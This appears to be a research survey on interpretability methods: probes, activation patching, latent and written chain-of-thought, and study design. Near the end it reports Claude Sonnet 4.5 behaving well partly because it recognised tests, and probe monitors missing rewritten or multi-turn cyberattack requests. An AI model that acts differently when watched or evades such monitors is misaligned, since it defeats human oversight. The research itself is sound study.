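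Suppose each city's score is the sum of the points it gets from two routes. The stepwise route through Texas gives Austin 3 points, and the shortcut directly from Dallas gives it 1. If Texas is replaced with California, Sacramento gets 3 points and Austin keeps 1, so the answer changes even though the shortcut still works. If the strengths are reversed, Austin keeps 3 points after the swap and Sacramento gets only 1. The answer stays the same, although the stepwise route supplied a quarter of Austin's original score. The answer therefore changes only when the stepwise route outweighs the shortcut, and the stepwise route may still contribute when the answer stays the same.

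This holds only if the swap leaves the route at its normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. In the second case, setting the Texas contribution to −2 and the California contribution to +2 would leave Austin with 3 − 2 = 1 point and Sacramento with 2, so the answer would change even though the shortcut is normally three times as strong. Reporting the change in scores at normal strength would give a better estimate of each route's share.

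*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that the representations a model is ready to put into words also carry the intermediate steps of its silent reasoning. The online post *small models have a global workspace* uses 90 two-step questions to compare reading the intermediate step with swapping it. The last two columns of its table cover only the questions that each model answered correctly.

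| Model | Right answers | Intermediate step readable | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37 | 26 | 18 |

The intermediate step was readable for more than half of the GPT-2 models' correct answers, but no swap changed their answers as intended. The models may have relied on shortcuts, or the swap may not have reached the representation they used. The models gave only 22 correct answers in total, so the lack of successes is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%.

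### Search patterns in continuous latent thoughts

A language model normally turns its final activation into a word and uses that word as its next input. Coconut, a training method for reasoning without words, feeds the activation back in instead. These activations are called latent thoughts, and the feedback loop is called recurrence. CODI, a related method, trains a model to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts.

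Coconut's developers tested it on questions that require following links through a graph from one category to another. After each latent thought, they measured the probability the model gave to the categories it could have reached by then. The model spread the probability over several candidates after early thoughts and concentrated it on those leading to the target after later ones. The developers interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores every path one step at a time.

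Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether this pattern depends on recurrence. They trained Coconut, CODI and several controls from GPT-2 small, separately for the graph task and for grade-school arithmetic. One control showed the same search pattern although it used learned pause tokens in place of latent thoughts, so nothing fed back from one token to the next. It was trained in the same stages as Coconut.

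Another control kept the recurrence but mixed up the training stages 30% of the time. Its probability on the right candidates was instead highest at the start and fell with depth, yet it still answered 96.0% of the graph questions correctly. The original pattern is therefore neither specific to recurrence nor necessary for high accuracy.

Decoding intermediate numbers gave a similar result. Earlier studies of CODI had found the intermediate numbers of a calculation in its latent thoughts and concluded that the model used the thoughts as a scratchpad. In the new comparison, such numbers appeared more often in the pause-token control than in CODI. In every model, the order of the thoughts also quickly stopped matching the order of the written steps after the first few steps.

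### Removing and restoring latent thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the latent thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | Graph task (%) | Thoughts removed (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Thoughts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
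| Pause tokens, no recurrence | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut did almost as well on the graph task without its thoughts, even though the search pattern had seemed to explain its success there. In arithmetic, it lost 78% of its correct answers without them, while CODI lost 39% and the model with pause tokens lost 19%. A single label such as "used" or "bypassed" would hide these differences, so Aswal and colleagues treat use as a matter of degree that depends on the model and the task.

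Removing the latent thoughts improved the arithmetic performance of the model trained with mixed stages. Its training included examples from other stages throughout, so a prompt without latent thoughts may have been closer to its training data than to ordinary Coconut's. This suggests that part of Coconut's large drop could come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the loss of information.

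In a second experiment, Aswal and colleagues tested what information the thoughts contain. As in causal tracing, they ran the model on a different problem, restored activations from the original one, and measured how far the output returned to normal. For the graph task, restoring the prompt's activations worked well, but restoring the thoughts had no effect. For arithmetic, restoring all six thoughts together brought the output of Coconut and CODI closer to normal than restoring any other set of positions, although restoring single thoughts had little effect.

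The graph result also makes one kind of redundancy less likely, where the prompt and the thoughts each hold enough information for the answer. In that case, removing the thoughts would do no harm, but restoring them should help, and it didn't. The test isn't conclusive, because the other problem's prompt supports its own answer and may have outweighed the restored thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues provide further evidence that use comes in degrees, though it is weaker than the differences in the table. They found the directions in each thought to which the model's loss is most sensitive and changed the thought's strength along them. On the graph task, removing these directions did not reduce accuracy, but multiplying their strength by large factors, up to 100, changed more of Coconut's answers than doing the same to random directions. This shows that the later computation can respond to the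 thoughts, but, like steering, it is little evidence of how much they matter at their normal strength.

When they repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, removing the thoughts again left graph accuracy unchanged. In arithmetic, the accuracy of the model with pause tokens fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, a larger share than Coconut lost (33.2% to 12.1%), so strong dependence on the thought positions is not a sign of recurrent reasoning. Restoring the thoughts recovered little in either model, so both may need something in those positions but store little about the particular problem there.

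### What replaces a thought

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set each of six latent thoughts to zero, one at a time, in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3-4B, and counted how often the answer changed. In arithmetic, the rate reached 10 to 20% or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. The effect varied between steps and was often largest in the middle.

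This is consistent with Aswal and colleagues' view that arithmetic depends more on latent thoughts. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a free numerical answer can change in many more ways than a choice among a few options. The changed answers also include wrong answers that became right or changed to a different wrong answer.

Li and colleagues tested how the thoughts affect one another by altering one and measuring how the output changed when the model answered directly from a later one. In models that write out their reasoning, most of the influence passed from one step to the next. In the latent models, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went directly from an early thought to the last. Interpreting six latent thoughts as six consecutive steps of reasoning would therefore misdescribe how these models compute.

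Two ways of reading the same thoughts also gave different results on yes-or-no questions where repeated runs had produced both answers. Scoring "Yes" and "No" in the normal answer format suggested that the model had settled on one answer early. Inserting the thought into a separate prompt and reading the next-word probabilities suggested that both answers remained possible until the final step. The second method shows that the thoughts still contained information about the alternative, but not that the model would have used it.

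Setting a latent thought to zero is a drastic change, and a chess experiment shows how much the result depends on what replaces the thought. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to use four latent thoughts in place of part of its written analysis, then improved the model with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of its moves were legal in 100 positions.

| What filled the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
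|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the thoughts with the average thought or with random vectors did no harm, even though neither contained any information about the board. The collapse with zeros comes from giving the model an input it had never encountered, a problem that Li and Janson call spoofing. Someone who tried only zeros would wrongly conclude that the model depends almost entirely on its thoughts.

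The zeros in the study by Li and colleagues may have had a similar effect, so the study's rates could overstate how much the models use the content of each thought. Kshirsagar's result shows that an arithmetic experiment should include replacements that resemble the model's normal thoughts, such as thoughts from another problem. It doesn't show that latent thoughts in general are empty, because it measures chess legality rather than arithmetic accuracy, and the model still wrote three of the five sections of its analysis in words.

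### Editing written reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers can edit this text and have the model answer from the edited version, which shows whether the answer depends on what the text states. They can also patch the activations at the text's positions at a given layer without changing the text, which shows whether later layers still use information from those positions.

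Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, edited single steps. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, ended the reasoning there with the words "The final result is", and measured the probability of the answer that the model had reached after its full chain. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) of a step $s$ averages the two effects:

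$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p_{1}(s) - p_{1}(s')| + |p_{0}(s) - p_{0}(s')|\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the altered step, $p_1$ is the probability of the answer with the earlier steps intact, and $p_0$ is the probability with the earlier steps altered.

The second comparison detects steps that repeat earlier information. Suppose a model finds the answer and then checks it. If the earlier work is intact, altering the check might lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.97. If the earlier work is altered, altering the check might lower it from 0.70 to 0.20. The score is the average drop, (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255, whereas the first comparison alone would suggest that the check hardly matters.

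Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer, meaning a score of 0.005 or less. In a later version of the study, which includes models from 2026, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of competition mathematics problems were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were passages where the model appeared to check its own work.

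A low score can have other causes. After the third step of a long solution, a model may have almost no chance of giving the right answer whether or not that step is correct. Both differences are then close to zero, even if later steps depend on that step. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps have higher scores on average, as this explanation predicts. Changing numbers is also a weak test of a step that contributes a plan, such as a decision to factor an expression.

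They also found a direction in the activations that affects whether a model follows a step. They calculated the difference between the average activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added this difference to the model's activations while it read a step that had altered numbers and that it had previously ignored. In a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, this turned 55.0% of right answers into wrong ones on one set of problems, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same length.

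At the most effective layer, subtracting the direction at altered steps that had misled the model restored the right answer in 55.7% of cases, compared with 26.9% for a random vector. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, where adding the direction changed 17.6% of answers and increasing attention to the step changed 24.8%.

### Patching activations at the written steps

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) left the text unchanged and patched the activations at its tokens. They ran each question with and without a chain of thought, then replaced the activations at the chain's positions in one layer with activations from the run without it. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the chain. Their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) compares how much each patch lowers the log-probability of the reference answer:

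$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{chain}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{chain}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

They set the score to zero if both drops are tiny. A score of 1 means only the chain's positions mattered. They interpret a score near 0 as a sign that the model may have reached its answer without using the written reasoning.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the average score over layers was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct and 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. It was 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning but lacks that model's specialised training. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.0014, and Qwen3-4B scored zero in every layer. Scores were also near zero on questions about common misconceptions, while arithmetic problems with several steps tended to score higher than simple ones.

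Averaging over layers makes some of these scores misleadingly low. If a model scores 1 in the two layers where it reads its written reasoning and 0 in the other 38, its average is 0.05. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also point out that information can leave the chain's positions in an early layer, so patching those positions in later layers has no effect. This can't easily explain the result for Qwen3-4B, whose score was zero even in the earliest layers.

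A near-zero score can also result from the control, because positions outside the chain include the question, and damaging the question can make the answer less likely. Suppose patching the chain lowers the log-probability of the answer by 1.0 and patching the control positions lowers it by 1.2. The score is zero, even though patching the chain cuts the answer's probability to 37% of its original value. A near-zero score therefore doesn't establish a bypass unless $\Delta_{\text{chain}}$ is small, so the two drops should appear separately in the results. The published layer-by-layer comparisons also cover only 20 questions per model.

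### Redundancy in written reasoning

Redundancy could plausibly explain many of the low scores for single written steps. The same result often appears several times in a long solution, and the question remains available throughout. The True-Thinking Score accounts for repetition in earlier steps by altering them, but a model that can solve the problem directly from the question may still ignore a wrong number in its reasoning. The step would then look decorative even if the model normally relies on it.

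Problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning would help interpret low step scores. If the chain as a whole is necessary but every step has a low score, the model cannot be bypassing the chain to reach its answer. The low scores would have to come from repetition, steps whose effects appear only later, or edits too small to matter.

Zhao and colleagues' pruning experiment provides some evidence from removing steps together. They ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions by score, deleted a share of them and gave the model the shortened text. Deleting up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, preserved most of the model's accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Because the low-scoring steps were deleted together, redundancy among them cannot by itself explain the preserved accuracy. They could still have repeated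 information in the steps that remained.

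## Combining probes and interventions in one study

Probes and interventions can give opposite results at the same site. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear example, though in a vision transformer rather than a language model. The model divides an image into patches, processes each patch as a token, and computes its answer from an additional summary token. Huang and Chang trained it to count between 1 and 10 black shapes until it made no errors on the test images.

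They then took pairs of images with different numbers of objects and copied activations from one run to the other. In the middle layers, patching the token of an object that appeared in both images could change the count from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, although linear probes recovered the count only weakly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probe accuracy on the summary token also passed 90% by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

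The probes alone would have pointed to object tokens in the final layers, which the model no longer needs. Patching alone identified the influential tokens in the middle layers but not what information they carry. A further test makes it unlikely that they hold the total count. Huang and Chang took an image of four objects and a version with only one of them, a rectangle. Patching the rectangle's token from the first image into the second raised the model's count from 1 to 2. Adding one square's token raised it to 3 in some layers, but adding two squares' tokens never raised it to 4. Together with the weak probe results, this suggests that each token carries a partial signal about the other objects.

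The probes' weak results in the middle layers may partly reflect limited training data and a harder task. They had about 750 training images and had to pick the exact count from ten options, while a patch only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. But the same probes succeeded in the final layers, so the count is clearly harder to read linearly in the middle layers.

Probe and intervention results can also differ in language models. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes on the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested could predict the rhyme word of a couplet's second line from activations at the line break before it. Patching the activations at the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of samples.

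### What each combination of results leaves open

| Probe | Intervention | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Decodes the property | Changes the output as predicted | The model uses the property; the intervention also moved a correlated property; it opened a path that is normally inactive; the model can respond to the property but gives it little weight in ordinary runs |
| Decodes the property | Has no effect | The model encodes the property incidentally; another site holds a copy; later layers overwrite this site; the probe reads a different direction from the one the model uses |
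| Fails | Changes the output | The site carries the property in a form the probe cannot read; it carries a different or partial variable; the intervention caused general damage |
| Fails | Has no effect | The property is absent from this site; it is present but unused, in a form the probe cannot read; both tests were too weak |

Even when a probe can decode information and interventions at the same layer change the answer, several explanations remain. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied how audio-language models handle prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. Probes could decode prosody at a late layer, and both patching and steering there shifted the answer. But without intervention, the models' answers reflected only part of this information.

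When a probe can decode a property but intervening on it has no effect, the choice of direction matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested models trained on both images and text. One of them, BAGEL, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, a probe restricted to one direction was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. In the generation pathway, halving the activations' component along one direction lowered performance on a spatial task by 16.8 percentage points more than on a logic task.

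The variance along a direction is also a poor guide to its importance. In another model, Chameleon-7B, removing a direction that accounted for about 0.14% of the variance in layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points but did not reduce accuracy on a logic task.

### A study design

A study that combines the methods can rule out many of these explanations if it proceeds in this order:

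1. Write down at least two routes to the answer, with the intermediate variables of each.
2. Build inputs on which the routes predict different outputs, in an ordinary run or after a swap.
3. Train probes, with controls, to find sites that might hold the variable.
4. Fix the sites, the measure of success and the predicted outputs.
5. Swap the property at those sites.
6. Compare the results with random swaps and swaps of another property.
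7. Check that the altered activations stay within their normal range.
8. Repeat the swap at several sites jointly.
9. Repeat everything on templates that played no part in the earlier steps.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that had to report the order of some objects after a series of shuffles. Before giving any results, they listed four algorithms the models might use and worked out what probing and patching should find for each. Suppose there are 16 shuffles. If a model applies one shuffle per layer, a probe at layer 3 should recover about 3 of the 16 successive orders. If each layer merges neighbouring groups of shuffles, the groups double in length each time, and the probe should recover about 8.

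The models consistently learned either this merging algorithm or a variant that first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even. In the variant, a probe can decode whether the total is odd or even within a fixed number of layers, however long the series is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) likewise describes three ways a model could retrieve an item linked to another in its prompt, and represents each as a causal model with one intermediate variable.

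### A worked example

Suppose a language model completes prompts like "The limit is 10 kg. Parcels over the limit go by truck and the others go by bike. This red parcel weighs 30 kg, so it goes by". The limit, the weight, the colour and the vehicle for each group vary between prompts. The model could take at least three routes:

- **Comparison:** it compares the weight with the limit, stores "over" or "not over", and looks up the vehicle for that group.
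- **Size shortcut:** it ignores the limit and treats any parcel above 15 kg as over it. This would often work if most limits in the training data were near 15 kg.
- **Direct:** it gets from the weight, limit and rule to the vehicle in one step, without storing whether the parcel is over the limit.

The researcher first chooses prompts on which these routes come apart. The prompt above is the base, and two others are sources:

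| Prompt | Limit | Weight | Over the limit? | Vehicle if over | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 kg | 30 kg | Yes | Truck | Truck |
| 18 kg source | 20 kg | 18 kg | No | Bike | Truck |
| 8 kg source | 5 kg | 8 kg | Yes | Bike | Bike |

To find candidate sites, the researcher trains probes for "over the limit" on prompts balanced so that neither the weight nor the vehicle alone predicts the label. Each weight is over the limit in half of its prompts, and half the prompts in both the "over" and "not over" groups use a truck and half use a bike. These probes still can't distinguish the routes, because if an activation holds the weight and the limit along two directions, a linear probe can subtract one from the other itself.

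Suppose the probes point to the end of "30 kg" in layer 12. The next table gives the results expected under each route if later layers use this site. For the direct route, the expected results are the same whether the site carries the weight or the vehicle.

| Test | Comparison | Size shortcut | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer to the 18 kg source | Truck | Bike | Truck |
| Probe for "over the limit" | Succeeds | May succeed | May succeed |
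| Base, with the site copied from the 18 kg source | Bike | Truck | Truck |
| Base, with the site copied from the 8 kg source | Truck | Bike | Bike |
| Base, with the site copied from a prompt that differs only in colour | Truck | Truck | Truck |

The ordinary answers can rule out the size shortcut, and the swaps then separate the other two routes. If the site stores the comparison, copying from the 18 kg source gives the base a "not over", so the answer should change to "bike". If the site stores the weight, the answer should stay "truck", because 18 kg is over the base's limit of 10 kg. It should also stay "truck" if the site stores the vehicle, because the source's vehicle is a truck. With the 8 kg source, the answer should stay the same only if the site stores the comparison, which guards against mistaking general damage from the swap for success.

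The two swaps should be scored separately, because at a site with no effect the model would output "truck" both times and match the comparison route on half of the swaps. A failure at one site doesn't refute that route, since a model that follows it should represent the weight at earlier sites and the vehicle at later ones. If the model follows the direct route, the prediction is stronger, because no site should pass both swaps. The researcher should choose the site on one set of prompts and test it on another, much as Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of their intervention on 125 examples and confirmed it on 125 others.

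A site could also pass both swaps if it carries the source's weight and limit together and later layers compare them. The 18 kg source would then still count as "not over" and the 8 kg source as "over". To test this, the researcher can look for a smaller subspace that carries only the weight and copy that from the 8 kg source into the base. If later layers do the comparison, the base's answer should change to "bike", because 8 kg is below the base's limit.

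The remaining steps deal with problems that this table cannot show. The altered activation should resemble activations from ordinary prompts about parcels within the limit. If a swap at one site has no effect, swapping at both that site and the final token may reveal a second copy of the information. In Gemma-3-27B, for instance, patching any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect on the rhyme, but patching five together redirected it in 46% of samples.

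New templates can test how abstract the property is. For example, a prompt could include a rule that library books more than 14 days late incur a fine. If copying "over" from a parcel prompt into this one also makes the model charge the fine, the site carries something more general than a fact about parcels. If it doesn't, the model may still make the same comparison for books at a different site or in a different form.

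### Stating what would count against the claim

Setting the predictions in advance matters because this design leaves many choices open, such as the layer, the size of the subspace and the measure of success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a researcher cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), the researchers recorded each prediction before reading the relevant data, then marked it as passed, failed or unscoreable. The unscoreable category is useful for interventions because a faulty intervention is not evidence for or against a route.

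A prediction also depends on assumptions that the experiment may not test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers should list these assumptions. For activation patching, these assumptions include that the patch doesn't open a dormant path and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour. Under the proposal, a paper would say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, number its assumptions, test at least one of them or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

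Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 10 papers, although six discussed them in part. They also reported no such section in 30 more papers, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. Researchers can also test an assumption without giving it a section. For example, Wang and colleagues measured how far their GPT-2 circuit fell short of the full model, but did not list completeness as a numbered assumption.

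One objection is that research on model internals is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They also accept that standard sections could become a formality, which seems the more serious risk. In the parcel study, for example, the statement "the patch opens no dormant path" would be only a formality without the range check.

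The measurement method itself can also be faulty. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that at first looked like findings. One method measured how much of a direction lies within a subspace for moral content. At the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse a request, directions known to carry moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions reached 0.56, so a low score there could not show that a direction lacked moral content.

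In Llama-3.1-8B, one patch shifted the model's moral judgment consistently but had erratic effects on refusal. The erratic results came from the refusal prompts rather than a broken method, because the model already refused 83 to 100% of them and the patch could raise that rate only slightly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recommends measuring a second outcome that the same patch should change, and calculating in advance how small an effect the experiment could detect.

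Comparing models at the same layer number can also mislead, because one model's answer may be settled by that layer while another's is not. A score comparing the effects of adding and removing harmful content differed by 1.03 between Llama and OLMo at layer 16, but by only 0.26 at layer 12, before Llama's answer was settled. All six failures come from one research programme on four models, and each appeared in only one or two of the models.

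A random direction may be too easy a comparison, even with a sound instrument. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The study tested whether a model uses this cue again when it later explains its answer. In the strongest case, changing the activations along a direction that encoded the cue affected the explanation clearly more than changing them along a random direction matched to the activations' spread.

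Eftekharizadeh then ran the same procedure with the cue labels scrambled. The resulting direction no longer identified the cue but still produced 61 to 76% of the effect. The proposal is to count only the excess:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention on the property, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of an intervention built the same way from scrambled labels. If these effects are 1.0 and 0.7, only the difference of 0.3 is evidence about the property. For the parcel study, this means also fitting a subspace to shuffled "over" and "not over" labels and swapping that subspace. The two interventions should also change the activations by similar amounts. In a fourth model, one result passed the scrambled-label test, but its meaning was unclear because the two interventions changed the activations by different amounts.

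Under this proposal, a failed test supports only the verdict "not established". That is a sensible default for a single test, but repeated failures should eventually count against the hypothesis. If tests of the comparison route fail at every candidate site, both individually and jointly, and the same methods work for the parcel's weight and vehicle, the direct route becomes the better explanation.

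### When prediction is enough

Some users of probes don't need to know which route a model takes. A monitor that flags dangerous requests has to identify them correctly, which it can do by reading a property that the model never uses. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should judge methods by measurable success on well-chosen tasks and that partial understanding is often enough. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, largely because it could recognise them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases, although they understood little of the mechanism.

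Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is weak evidence about other conditions unless it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. The two positions overlap, since Google DeepMind's team also recommends testing on different data and accepts a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism as a suitable task. A monitor would still need tests on different data even if its probe were proven to read the property that drives the model's answer, because the probe's threshold could be badly placed for a new kind of input.

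In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show that a probe's error rate can depend heavily on conditions such as prompt length. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of those in very long ones. Averaging dilutes the signal in long prompts. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 1 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score 0, the average is about 0.0001.

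The design they selected instead takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones, although its training data contained no long prompts. But it also missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42.46% of those that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Its success on long prompts did not extend to these other changes, so each kind of change needs to be tested separately.

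Other probes have held up better. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for errors in matching names with tasks kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. It kept that advantage in five models when two changes were made at once.

Probes can also fail when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes mostly survive quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, but often stop working after fine-tuning. The property usually remains in the activations, but along a different direction from the one the probe uses. Developers can miss this failure unless they retest the probe after each update. They can sometimes repair the probe without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones.
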